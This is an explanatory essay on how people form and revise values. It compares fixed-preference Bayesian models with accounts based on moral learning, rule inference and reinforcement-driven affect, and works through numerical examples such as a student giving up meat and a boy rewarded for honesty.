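# How people acquire and revise values: models beyond Bayesian inference over fixed preferences

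## Fixed preferences and Bayesian updating

What people care about changes over time. Research on this, under names such as preference change and value change, draws on economics, philosophy and psychology, and more recently on artificial intelligence, where researchers want machines that can learn what a person wants and act on it. Much of the formal work in these fields assumes that a person's basic preferences stay the same, and that when they seem to change, she is responding to new information, which she weighs by the rules of probability. Rival models give a larger role to feeling, habit, new concepts, argument, commitment and the influence of other people.

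A student eats meat without thinking about it, and a year later she refuses it. The dispute is over whether only her beliefs about farms have changed, or also what she cares about.

### Preferences, utility and reward

A *value* is something that a person cares about and that guides her choices, such as honesty, her sister's happiness or the welfare of pigs. A *preference* is narrower and ranks one alternative over another, such as lentils over a burger. Decision theorists usually require a rational person's preferences to be complete (she can rank any two alternatives or count them equal) and transitive (if she prefers lentils to soup and soup to a burger, she prefers lentils to the burger).

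Some preferences depend on others. The student may prefer one canteen to another only because she thinks it is cheaper, and she will lose that preference if its prices rise. A *fundamental preference* ranks outcomes whose descriptions already include everything that matters to the person, so on the standard view no new fact about the world can change it.

A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Many functions can express the same ranking. In an example from *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a learner estimates another agent's hidden utility function from its preferences and finds a different function that produces exactly the same preferences. Choice under uncertainty also depends on how strong the preferences are, so a ranking is not enough. The *expected utility* of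 an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. According to standard theory, a rational person should choose the option with the highest expected utility.

Reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and error in machines and animals, has two terms that invite confusion with these. *Reward* is the signal that reinforces what a learner has just done or thought. A *value function* is the learner's estimate of the future reward to expect from a given state, which textbooks write as

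V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow state s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The smell of frying onions outside the canteen feeds nobody, but it puts a hungry student in a state from which she expects reward soon. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes recent work suggesting that people represent both quantities, the intrinsic reward of outcomes and what they expect to gain from actions as means. Neither is the same thing as a value in the ordinary sense, whatever the name "value function" may suggest. Nor is reward the same as utility. A utility function only ranks outcomes, whereas reward changes the learner who receives it.

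### Bayes' rule over utility functions

*Bayesian updating* means revising the probabilities of a given set of hypotheses by how well each predicted the evidence. The set is the *hypothesis space*. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, brought this method to the design of a *value learner*, an AI system that learns what people value and acts on it. An agent that reinforcement learning defines has the goal of maximising its expected reward, and Dewey argued that this goal does not match human goals. He proposed to give the agent a pool of possible utility functions instead, with a probability for each that depends on the agent's history of interaction with the world. If U is one candidate utility function and h the history so far, Bayes' rule supplies the probability:

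P(U | h) = P(h | U) × P(U) / Σ P(h | U′) × P(U′)

Here P(U) is the probability of the candidate before any evidence, and P(h | U) says how likely the history would be if U were the right one. The sum in the denominator runs over every candidate U′ in the pool and makes the probabilities add up to one. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected utility, averaged over the whole pool:

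choose the action a that maximises Σ P(U | h) × E[U | a, h]

In a hypothetical example, a canteen's ordering system applies the rule to two candidate utility functions for the student, one that depends on taste alone and one that depends on taste and animal suffering. It starts by giving them probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent. On any given day, the student has a 20 per cent chance of ordering lentils under the first function and an 80 per cent chance under the second. After one order of lentils, the probability of the second function rises from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent. It rises to 64 per cent after a second order and about 88 per cent after a third.

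The result of this calculation depends mostly on P(h | U), the assumed link between what a person cares about and what she does. Bayes' rule does not supply that link, and Dewey says the designer must tell the system what counts as evidence about the utility function. *Desiderata for a model of human values*, an essay on what a usable definition of human values would need, objects that Dewey's proposal gives people and the AI no criterion for judging whether a candidate function is correct. The essay also notes that a utility function is implicitly static, while human values keep evolving. In the canteen example, if the system had first recorded a hundred burgers and took every order as evidence about one unchanging function, the student would have to order lentils about a hundred times just to return the odds to where they began. The entry on value learning at LessWrong, a forum where many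 AI safety researchers write, adds that an advanced AI could itself affect the values it is trying to learn.

### The case for fixed preferences

The classic defence of unchanging preferences is *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), by the economists Stigler and Becker (1977). The maxim is usually taken to mean that argument has to stop once a disagreement turns out to be one of taste. Stigler and Becker instead take it to mean that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains. Nobody disputes about either, because both stay as they are and are the same for everybody.

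In Stigler and Becker's model, a household uses market goods, time and skill to produce more basic commodities, Z₁ to Zₘ. Its unchanging utility function, U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), ranges over these commodities rather than the goods themselves. On this account, someone who listens to more and more good music has become more skilled at appreciating it, while her tastes have stayed the same. Past listening builds up what they call "consumption capital", so each unit of appreciation takes less time and fewer goods to produce, and she consumes more appreciation. Heroin has the opposite effect because each use runs down the capital from which the user produces "euphoria", making euphoria harder to produce. If the user's demand for euphoria hardly falls in response, she will take more and more of the drug while getting less and less out of it.

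Strictly speaking, the music lover has learned a skill, not a fact, and Stigler and Becker write mostly about prices and incomes. *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) describes a version, standard in rational choice theory, in which only information changes preferences. A rational person's preferences over fully described outcomes stay fixed, and her preferences over less fundamental options, such as policies or meals, change only as she learns which outcomes those options are likely to bring. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey formalized this idea in 1977, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Each possible world w has a utility u(w), and the utility of a proposition X, written U(X), is the average of u over the worlds where X is true, weighted by their probability. When the person accepts a new proposition A, the probabilities change but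 u does not, and her utility for X becomes U(A∩X), the weighted average over the worlds where both A and X are true.

The student's story fits this model easily. Suppose that a burger from an animal that lived tolerably has a utility of 10 for her, a plate of lentils 2, and a burger from an animal that suffered −10. At first she puts the chance of suffering at 30 per cent. The expected utility of the burger is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4, which is higher than that of the lentils. During the year she watches a documentary and reads some inspection reports, and her estimate rises to 90 per cent. The burger's expected utility is now 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, so she orders lentils. Her choice changes once her estimate passes 40 per cent, although the three utilities stay the same. The standard account explains the change entirely by the facts she learned about farms.

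Assuming stable tastes forces the investigator to keep looking for a cause when behaviour changes. Anybody can explain any behaviour by saying that tastes have changed, and Stigler and Becker complained that economists who did so had left the problem for someone else to solve. The assumption also yields predictions. If the student's utilities never changed, the same reports would have put her off meat a year earlier, and proof that the reports were false would bring her back to it.

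With fixed preferences, it is also clear what it means for learning to make a person better off. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, recall I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that, under broad conditions, free evidence cannot lower a rational person's expected utility. With her original beliefs, the student eats the burger and expects a utility of 4. If she could learn the truth for free before ordering, she would eat the burger in the good case and lentils in the bad one, and would expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. The two figures are comparable because they use the same utilities. If the documentary might also change her utilities, it is no longer obvious which set to use.

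Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and they ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. Economists found it useful enough that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they largely stopped discussing preference change. But its usefulness for research doesn't show that it describes people accurately, because a model can reproduce every purchase a household makes and still be wrong about the thinking behind those purchases.

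### Three questions about values

Writers on this subject often do not distinguish between how a person's values form, how she finds out what they are, and how someone else can infer them.

Explaining how values form means identifying what caused them. For the student, that means describing what happened between her first burger and her last that led her to care about animals, which might not have involved any inference on her part.

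A person may have to find out what she values. She may not know, for example, how much a pig's suffering matters to her until she has to choose a meal. London and Mohseni report that Cyert and DeGroot modelled this uncertainty in the 1970s by treating a person's values as an unknown parameter that she learns about through Bayesian updating. The model suits *value discovery*, in which someone finds out what she already valued, but not *value change*, in which she comes to value something new, although the two may feel much the same to her.

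The observer faces the same problem as Dewey's value learner. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a person's reward function (the rule that assigns rewards) from her behaviour, also addresses this problem. These methods usually assume that the person already acts nearly as well as she could. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its observer tries to recover the reward function of someone who is still learning how to act. The paper proves guarantees of success for some algorithms and shows that no guarantee is possible in other settings. But it still assumes that the learner's reward function is fixed from the start and that only her conduct improves.

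Explaining how an observer can infer a person's values doesn't explain how the person formed them. A meteorologist may track a storm using Bayes' rule, though the storm itself does no Bayesian updating. Similarly, an AI system might track a person's values quite accurately by Bayesian updating even if those values formed through imitation or disgust.

### Three ways to depart from the standard account

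People's values may change without any weighing of evidence. Suppose the student comes down with a stomach virus the night after eating a burger. She knows the burger didn't make her ill, because her flatmates ate pasta and caught the same virus, but she still can't bear to eat another one. Her preference has changed, though she has no reason to revise her beliefs about burgers.

The hypothesis space itself may also change. Bayes' rule redistributes probability only among the possibilities a person already has in mind, and it does not determine how much probability to give a new one. If the student had never distinguished "eating dinner" from "paying someone to harm an animal", no amount of evidence could have moved her from one description to the other until she did. Decision theorists call this awareness growth. It need not overturn her fundamental preferences, because she may simply be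 ranking outcomes that she had previously treated as one.

Alternatively, the fundamental preferences may change. Dietrich and List describe a capitalist businessman who survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity, and a racist who gives up his racism after bonding with a new neighbour. It seems forced to say that these people merely learned something from the crash or the friendship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds physiological evidence, such as the correlation of feeding behaviour with blood sugar, and evidence from introspection, citing Shakespeare's Benedick, who remarks that a man may love meat in his youth and be unable to endure it in old age. A defender of fixed preferences can always reply that the person lacked some more specific fact before the change, though this reply has its own problems.

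The student's case shows how hard it can be to tell a change of belief from a change of fundamental preference. Suppose she had put the chance of suffering at 90 per cent all along, but a burger from an animal that suffered used to have a utility of 6 for her. The expected utility of eating a burger was then 6.4, and she ate it. If that 6 later drops to −10, the expected utility falls to −8, just as it did when her beliefs changed, and an observer who sees only her orders cannot tell which happened. Knowing that she watched the documentary does not settle the question, because it may have informed her, or its pictures may have made her care about something she already knew. It would help to know what she believed a year ago.

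Preferences can be revised in an orderly way even if they are not fixed. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2009) compares three models of increasing scope. Classical conditioning explains every change of preference by new information. Jeffrey conditioning also allows changes in a person's prior beliefs, and generalised conditioning adds changes in the person's fundamental desires.

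In these models, people revise their probabilities and desires. In other theories, what changes is a person's *concepts*, the mental representations that group situations as alike. A theory of value change is *concept-level* if, in it, a person comes to care more or less about a concept, and her preferences over particular outcomes follow from the concepts she applies to them. On such a theory, the student's concept of meat changed, perhaps because it took on a bad feeling or came to include the animal. Because she did not re-rank burgers, bacon and gravy one at a time, but changed the concept that covers them all, she would now turn down even a stew she has never tasted.

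## Bayesian accounts of how people learn values

The standard account starts with an adult who already has values, but children have to acquire theirs from little evidence: a few adults, a few decisions, and an occasional scolding. Several psychologists and philosophers argue that Bayesian inference explains most of how they do this, much as it explains how they learn what "dog" means from a few examples.

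### Inferring whom other people care about

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, treat morality as a matter of trading one person's interests against another's. In their model, a person's utility in a state of the world s is a weighted sum of her own welfare and everybody else's:

U(s) = w_self × R_self(s) + (1 − w_self) × Σ aⱼ × Rⱼ(s)

R_self(s) is her own welfare, Rⱼ(s) is the welfare of person j, and aⱼ is the weight she gives to that person. If she had to settle on a separate weight for each individual, she would not know how to treat anyone new. The model therefore derives the weights from general principles:

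aⱼ = φⱼ + Σ wₚ × fₚ(j)

Here fₚ(j) is 1 if person j stands in relation p to her and 0 if not, and wₚ is how much that relation counts. Apart from the self, the model has five relations: kin, members of her own group, people with whom she exchanges favours, members of a wider cooperative community, and all people. The term φⱼ covers any feeling about j that these relations leave out, such as a small child's attachment to her mother.

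Adults rarely announce such weights, so the child has to infer them from what adults do. The model assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the act with the higher expected utility (EU):

P(x) = exp(β × EU(x)) / Σ exp(β × EU(x′))

The sum runs over all available acts. At β = 0 a person chooses at random, and she picks the best act more reliably as β increases.

Suppose a girl sees her aunt give up 10 units of welfare so that a stranger gains 30. The girl assumes that her aunt's w_self is 0.5 but doesn't know whether her aunt gives strangers a weight of 0.1 or 0.6. With the low weight, helping changes the aunt's utility by 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0.1 × 30 = −3.5. With the high weight, it changes it by +4. If β is 0.5, the aunt would help about 15 per cent of the time with the low weight and 88 per cent with the high weight, so seeing her help multiplies the odds of the high weight by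 about six. The stranger has no tie to the aunt except that both are people, so the girl also learns how her aunt would treat other strangers.

The learner in this model also assumes that members of a group have similar weights, scattered around a group average. She infers the average along with the weights of individuals, so she learns something about the rest of the group by watching one neighbour. Psychologists call such a model hierarchical.

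Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. The learner saw between 500 and 2,000 distinct decisions, most of them made by her relatives and her own group. She soon estimated those people's weights well but remained unsure about the other group. The simulations show that a learner could recover moral weights from such data, but not that children do so, since no people took part. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, later drew on the approach to learn from real people's moral judgments, with autonomous vehicles in mind.

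### Learning rules from a few examples

Much of commonsense morality consists of rules, and a child who has learned a rule still has to work out what it covers. She may know that it was wrong to break a promise, but not whether it is also wrong to let her brother break his. Few parents explain this, yet most people end up with rules against doing certain things and far fewer rules against allowing them.

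*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) explains this by the *size principle*, which earlier research had applied to word learning. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates the principle with dice. A friend picks one die from a set with between six and ten sides and rolls it twelve times, and every roll comes out below six. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but so many low ones would be an odd coincidence for the ten-sided die. The six-sided die is about 460 times as likely as the ten-sided one to produce them.

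For rules, the size is the number of kinds of act that the rule forbids. If each example of a violation is a random draw from these, the probability of n examples is

P(examples | rule) = (1 / size)ⁿ

Suppose a narrow rule covers 4 kinds of act and a broad rule covers the same 4 and 12 others. Three examples that fit both rules have probability (1/4)³ = 1/64 under the narrow rule and (1/16)³ = 1/4,096 under the broad one, so they favour the narrow rule by 64 to 1. A child who initially thought the broad rule ten times as likely would then favour the narrow one by more than 6 to 1. The same reasoning applies to the promises, because those she breaks herself are a subset of those she breaks or allows others to break. If all the examples concern things that people did, she should conclude that the rule is about what people do rather than what they allow.

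Experiments support the basic prediction. According to the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), Nichols and his co-workers showed people violations in which someone's act caused a certain outcome. People extended the rule to other acts and other outcomes, but they applied it to someone who merely failed to prevent the outcome only if the training had included failures of that kind.

However, people inferred a rule about acts from just one such violation, and a single example would favour the narrow rule above by only 4 to 1. They may therefore have expected rules to be about acts before they began the task. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, tested whether this expectation could come from experience. They taught one group three rules against producing an outcome and another group three rules that also forbade allowing it. Both groups then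 learned a new rule, and the second group was more likely to think it also forbade allowing the outcome. Three training rules had more effect than one, and people who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to apply a new rule to accidents. Because this expectation shifts so easily, it could well be learned, although the experiments cannot rule out an innate starting point.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, varied the size of the group covered by the narrow hypothesis. They showed 480 adults an island with about a hundred cartoon inhabitants, in most versions divided into Hibbles and Glerks. The adults saw four members of one group do something, such as wear ribbons, and each time a voice said that this was against the rule. They then judged whether the rule also applied to the other group. If a rule applied to everyone,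 four offenders would be unlikely to all come from a small minority, so a Bayesian who sees this should conclude that the rule applies only to that minority. The second and third columns of the table show how often an unbiased Bayesian would extend the rule to the other group and how often the adults did. The last column gives the initial probability of a rule for everyone that would, under Bayes' rule, produce the adults' answers.

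| Offenders' group as a share of the island | Unbiased Bayesian | Adults | Initial probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 28% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | 91% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 69% |

The adults' answers moved in the predicted direction, but by much less than the formula predicts. Partington and colleagues suggest that people start with a bias towards rules that apply to everyone. But no single bias fits all three rows, because the initial probability would have to range from 69 per cent to near certainty. Either people started with very different initial probabilities, or they treated four examples as much weaker evidence than the formula implies. Among 120 children, the seven- and eight-year-olds responded to group size roughly as adults did, whereas the five- and six-year-olds showed no such pattern and mostly extended the rule to everyone.

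There may be good reason to give the examples less weight, because parents don't scold at random. They react to what they notice, and hitting is easier to notice than standing by, so a run of scoldings for things done is weaker evidence about the limits of the rule than 64 to 1 suggests. People seem to consider how a teacher chooses examples. In *Unspoken Rules* (2018), people who had learned only prohibitions inferred that everything else was allowed, and people who had learned only permissions inferred that everything else was forbidden. Those who had learned one of each still tended to assume that everything else was allowed, but less so when harm was possible.

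A learner can do all of this correctly and still end up with a bad rule. *Learning social rules* objects that learning a rule is different from asking what it is for. Somebody who grows up where only men vote will rationally infer that voting is for men. To criticise the rule, she has to look for a purpose that voting serves for men but not for women, and she will have trouble finding one. May makes a related point about American attitudes to gay people, which changed rapidly across age groups, ethnic groups and denominations. This probably happened because people discovered that a daughter or colleague they already loved or respected was gay, and could not reconcile this with what they had believed about gay people in general, rather than because some authority had supplied new examples of violations.

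### From known values to unknown ones

Behaviour shows only a small part of what people care about. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a scorpion in the bedroom. De Font-Reaulx would not want one there, though he has never had to run away from one. He has also never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want one either. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health.

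De Font-Reaulx argues that AI researchers have overestimated how irregular human values are, because a utility function records that someone prefers one outcome to another and leaves out why. In his account, most values are instrumental. How much a person values an outcome o is the sum of what it is worth to her for its own sake, r(o), and the difference she expects it to make to other outcomes x:

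V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Impact(o, x) compares a person's prospects regarding x if o happens with their prospects if it doesn't. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu shot. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0, and she thinks the shot would cut her risk from 10 to 4 per cent. The shot is then worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her, even if r is zero. It would be worth nothing if she learned she was already immune. An observer who concluded from her visit to the clinic that she enjoys being vaccinated would expect her to go even if she knew she was immune, and would miss that she cares about avoiding the flu.

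With this formula, someone who knows a few of Miriam's basic values and her beliefs about causes can predict her attitude to outcomes that have never occurred, such as a new kind of catastrophe. The examples are easy ones, however, since nearly everybody wants to avoid flu, scorpions and catastrophes. It would be harder to predict whether Miriam would report a friend for tax fraud, because that depends on how much she values honesty and friendship for their own sake, which the formula takes as given. When Miriam learns something new, V changes but r does not, so this is still the standard account of information and preference, with the links between preferences made explicit. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI system should do for someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it is harmless.

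### From inferring a value to holding it

Knowing what others value, however accurately, does not make a person share those values. An anthropologist can work out exactly how a village weighs the interests of cousins against those of strangers without changing her own values. Similarly, the adults who inferred that Glerks may not wear ribbons presumably had no wish to stop Glerks from wearing them.

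Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues see this difficulty and add a second stage to their model. The learner has *meta-values*, which are preferences about what values to hold. With *external alignment*, she wants her values to resemble those of the people she cares about. She picks the weights w that maximise

U_external(w) = −Σᵢ aᵢ × Σₚ (wₚ − wᵢₚ)²

where wᵢₚ is the weight she has inferred that person i gives to principle p, and aᵢ is how much she already cares about i. With the aᵢ held constant, the solution is an average of other people's weights, in which each person counts in proportion to how much the learner cares about her. If a girl cares three times as much about her mother as about a neighbour, and the mother's weight for kin is 0.6 and the neighbour's 0.2, the girl's will be 0.5.

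One change in values can then lead to others. A mother who cares about her group passes this concern on to her daughter, who begins to care about other members of the group and so takes on a little of their values. In the simulations, learners with a strong attachment to a caregiver ended up with nearly the same values as her, while those with a weak attachment moved towards the average of their group. A moral exemplar such as Martin Luther King could draw a population towards impartiality, and a demagogue could draw it away.

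An average never lies outside the range of what it averages, so external alignment cannot produce a concern that nobody has yet. For that the model relies on *internal alignment*, the wish to have principles that agree with one's feelings about particular people:

U_internal(w) = −Σᵢ (aᵢ − Σₚ wₚ × fₚ(i))²

Here aᵢ is how much the learner cares about person i, feelings included, and the inner sum is how much she would care based on her principles alone. Suppose she knows ten outsiders who fall under no principle except "all people", to which she gives a weight of 0.1. She then becomes fond of one of them, with φ = 1, and so cares about him at 1.1, of which her principles account for only 0.1. The weight that best fits all ten is the average of how much she cares about each, (9 × 0.1 + 1.1) / 10 = 0.2. She now cares twice as much about the other nine, although she has no particular feelings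 about them.

May thinks something close to this happened to American attitudes, and one of the paper's examples is a homophobic father who learns that his child is gay. In the simulations, the pace of change depended on whom people became attached to. When a quarter of the people in each generation formed an attachment to someone picked at random, a society that had favoured kin and group gave most of its weight to impartial principles within three generations. When people instead became attached to those they already saw often, impartial principles took about ten generations to overtake the others. With internal alignment switched off, attachments had almost no effect. Hatred of an individual narrowed a learner's concern by the same mechanism.

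In the second stage, the learner chooses her own weights by maximising a utility function, not by Bayesian inference. She has no hypotheses about which weights are true and no evidence for or against them. Bayes' rule supplies only the estimates wᵢₚ of what others value. The feelings φ come from love, stories, contact or argument. The model describes none of these sources, and the simulations set φ by hand. Probability theory does not require the father to change his principles either. As the paper concedes, he could restore consistency by making an exception for his child or by loving the child less.

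A Bayesian can redescribe external alignment as inference about moral truth. The girl would arrive at the same average if she believed that there is one correct set of moral weights, that each person's weights are a noisy measurement of it, and that the people she loves give the most accurate measurements. A small child may believe something like this about her mother. But this account assumes she has a theory of moral truth and of who has access to it, whereas the paper says only that people come to share the values of the people they value. The meta-values, which never change in the model, might better support the fixed-preference view. The learner would then resemble Stigler and Becker's music lover, who changes while something more basic stays constant, except that the change in the learner is in how much other people matter to her.

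### Discovering one's own values

Another way to keep the whole process Bayesian is to treat the learner's own values as something she infers. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, start from common remarks, such as that people thought they wanted something until they tried it, or that a goal they had long pursued turned out to be a social script. These remarks sound like corrected beliefs, and Wentworth and Lorell conclude that people have beliefs about their own values and revise them as they revise other beliefs. They contrast this with an adaptive system, which can "learn" by adjusting its behaviour without representing anything.

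If people have to find out what they value, they need evidence. Facts about the outside world do not establish what anyone should want, so Wentworth and Lorell propose that felt reward serves as evidence about values, rather than reinforcing behaviour as it does elsewhere in psychology. In their example, a diner tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, for the first time, enjoys them and concludes that he values them. When he hears that they are ant larvae, he feels disgusted and lowers his estimate of how much he values them. When someone tells him that they are very healthy, he raises it again without any new feeling, because he already believes that he values health. This last step is the kind of inference that de Font-Reaulx describes.

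On reflection, the diner decides that his disgust may come from an automatic aversion to insects in the mouth, and he discounts it as evidence about his values. Statisticians call this *explaining away*, and it follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose he begins with a 30 per cent probability that eating escamoles goes against his values, and expects to feel disgust 90 per cent of the time if it does and 20 per cent if it doesn't. Disgust then raises the probability to 66 per cent. But suppose he knows that the aversion would produce disgust nearly every time, so that he expects it 95 per cent of the time if eating them goes against his values and 90 per cent if it doesn't. The probability then rises only to 31 per cent. A theory in which disgust simply lowers the worth of whatever caused it would not predict this difference.

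The obvious objection is that much of what the proposal describes as discovering values is actually changing them. For example, a woman might devote her twenties to ballet, with diaries that make clear she loved it, and at forty be unable to sit through a performance. Saying that she has now discovered what she valued all along assumes a constant value behind both the love and the boredom, and the only evidence for that value is the theory that requires it. The diner's case doesn't support the proposal either, because if he likes escamoles at the first bite, he has discovered how they taste rather than what he values. Experiments in which choosing something makes people like it more also suggest that people can form values at the moment they seem to consult them.

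The best reply is that Bayesian inference can track a hidden quantity that changes, as when a navigator uses it to follow a ship that keeps altering course. The dancer can treat years of boredom as evidence that her values have changed, and a week of boredom during a bout of flu as noise. The proposal is mainly about how people think of their values, and people do distinguish "I grew out of it" from "I never really liked it". Read this way, the proposal allows for both discovery and change. It also explains less, because the change in what the dancer finds rewarding now enters the model as data, and the model doesn't explain what caused it.

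A further problem with the reply is that the dancer has only her own reactions and her beliefs about them to go on, whereas a navigator who suspects his radar can look out of the window. If she and her sister feel exactly the same things, one may dismiss as interference a feeling that the other thinks expresses her true self, and later feelings need not settle the disagreement. The student from the canteen has the same problem when pictures of a slaughterhouse make her feel sick. The nausea is strong evidence that she already cared about pigs if she takes it to express that concern, but hardly any evidence if she attributes it to the sight of blood. To apply Bayes' rule, she needs to know how likely the nausea would be if she did not care about pigs, and she could estimate that only if she already knew which of her reactions express her values.

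## How reward attaches value to concepts

The student's nausea puzzles her because she treats it as evidence about what she already values. In accounts based on reinforcement learning, the nausea may instead change her values by attaching a bad feeling to her concept of meat, so that she comes to care about something she did not care about before.

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) proposed a model of this kind to give AI designers a definition of human values they could use. Like de Font-Reaulx, he objected that utility functions leave out people's reasons. One of his examples is a game in which a child points to one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and get the one with two, even though they understand the rule. An observer who treated every choice as a preference would conclude that they want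 fewer treats.

### Sotala's model

The model traces reward to evolution, which favours animals that leave more descendants. No animal can observe how many descendants an action will bring. It can only feel such things as pain, hunger and pleasure, so evolution should favour animals whose rewards reliably steer them towards what helped their ancestors reproduce. These rewards can extend beyond food and safety. Sotala cites a simulation in which agents could do nothing useful for the first half of their lives. The best reward function made them enjoy practising simple skills they would need later, which may explain why children play. He also counts emotions as sources of reward. People feel sad when they lose a parent, a first love or a treasured possession, although these losses have nothing physical in common.

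Animals have to group situations into concepts, because an animal that treated every situation as new would learn nothing from its rewards. Suppose an action in situation s₁ brings a reward, and s₂, s₃, s₄ and s₅ each lead to s₁ in one step. Sotala expects the animal to form a single concept for s₂ to s₅, and to represent it as closer to s₁ than to situations many steps away. His evidence is a program that DeepMind trained to play Atari games. In *Space Invaders*, the program's internal representations of two screens were close together if it predicted similar scores from them and far apart if it predicted different scores, regardless of how alike the screens looked.

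This is weak evidence about people, because the program only had to learn how to score, whereas people form concepts for many purposes. For example, "Tuesday" and "prime number" are concepts even though the things they group share no particular reward.

Sotala suggests that a concept's *affect*, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant it feels, carries at least part of the brain's value function, which estimates future reward. He defines human values as concepts that group situations in which a person has received reward, so that she comes to value the concepts and the associated situations for their own sake. By this definition, honesty is one of a person's values if honest acts have brought her reward and the idea of honesty now feels good to her.

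Sotala cites two surveys in support. In one, teenagers' feelings about images associated with smoking, exercise and other health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. In the other, Americans' feelings about nuclear power predicted whether they supported it, even after the researchers accounted for respondents' general worldview. Both results fit the model, but they would also occur if people's feelings came from their opinions and habits.

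Affect also has to depend on circumstances, because food should attract a hungry person more than a full one. In Sotala's example, someone out alone at night begins to see the surroundings as "safe" or "dangerous", and a familiar route that was comfortable by day becomes repellent.

Finally, the feeling spreads from a thing to the situations that might lead to it. Someone afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then grow anxious about any occasion when a friend might suggest one, and then about whatever might lead to such an occasion. Sotala compares this to a reinforcement learner that passes its value estimate for one state back to the states before it.

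### A worked example

Sotala gives no equation for this process, but reinforcement learning has a standard one, called temporal-difference learning:

V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

V is the learner's current estimate for a situation, r is the reward that follows, and V′ is the estimate for the next situation. As before, γ makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The expression in brackets is the *prediction error*, the gap between what the learner expected and what it got. According to the dominant theory, dopamine neurons signal this error.

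Suppose a boy breaks a jug, goes to find his mother and owns up, and she hugs him for telling the truth. Let the hug be a reward of 1 and α be 0.5. No further reward follows the hug, so V′ is 0. The boy's estimate for owning up starts at 0 and rises to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. After a second hug for owning up, it rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, and after a third to 0.875. Each hug surprises him less than the one before, so it changes the estimate less.

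Going to find his mother never brings a reward by itself, but it leads to owning up. If γ is 0.9, the estimate for going to find her stays at 0 on the first occasion, because the estimate for owning up is still 0 when he sets out. On the second it rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225, and on the third to 0.45. In Sotala's terms, the good feeling has spread from the idea of owning up to the idea of going to find his mother.

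The boy then goes to stay with an aunt who listens to his confessions and goes back to her newspaper. Suppose he thinks of both women under one concept, "the grown-up in charge". The table continues the calculation for three occasions without a reward.

| Occasion | Reward | Estimate for going to find the grown-up | Estimate for owning up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
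| 3 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

The estimate for going to find the grown-up still rises on the fourth occasion, even though the hugs have already stopped, and for a while it is higher than the estimate for owning up. A feeling that has spread can therefore briefly outlast the one it came from. But both estimates eventually fall toward zero, and after ten confessions without a hug, the estimate for owning up is below 0.001.

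### Valuing something for its own sake

The decay matters because Sotala's definition concerns things that people value for their own sake. If the boy's estimate rises and falls with the hugs, it is only a belief about when hugs are coming. Defenders of fixed preferences could accept everything in the table and say that the boy always wanted hugs, learned that honesty brought them, and then learned that it no longer did. His values change only if he keeps caring about honesty after he stops expecting it to bring him anything.

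Sotala distinguishes intrinsic values, which persist after the original source of reward is gone, from instrumental values, which then lose their appeal. But he gives no rule for which kind a rewarded concept becomes, and the temporal-difference rule makes every rewarded concept an instrumental value.

The simplest repair is to assume that reward seldom stops completely. If one confession in five still earns the boy some warmth, his estimate will fluctuate around 0.2 instead of settling at zero. This assumption may explain much everyday decency, but it predicts that he will lie whenever he is certain that nobody will find out and that honesty will bring him no other reward.

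The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes offers another possibility in *Valence & Normativity* (2023). In his account, the brain gives every thought a *valence*, a measure of how appealing or aversive the thought is. Innate drives such as hunger, pain and the wish for approval sometimes set the valence directly. Otherwise, the brain guesses it from past experience. Byrnes calls this guess a self-fulfilling prophecy because it becomes the valence, which leaves no error to correct. In the notation above, the update becomes V ← V + α(V − V), which leaves V unchanged. Byrnes says that social drives probably led him to think it good to act with integrity, and that he now feels some pull towards it even when he knows he will not be caught.

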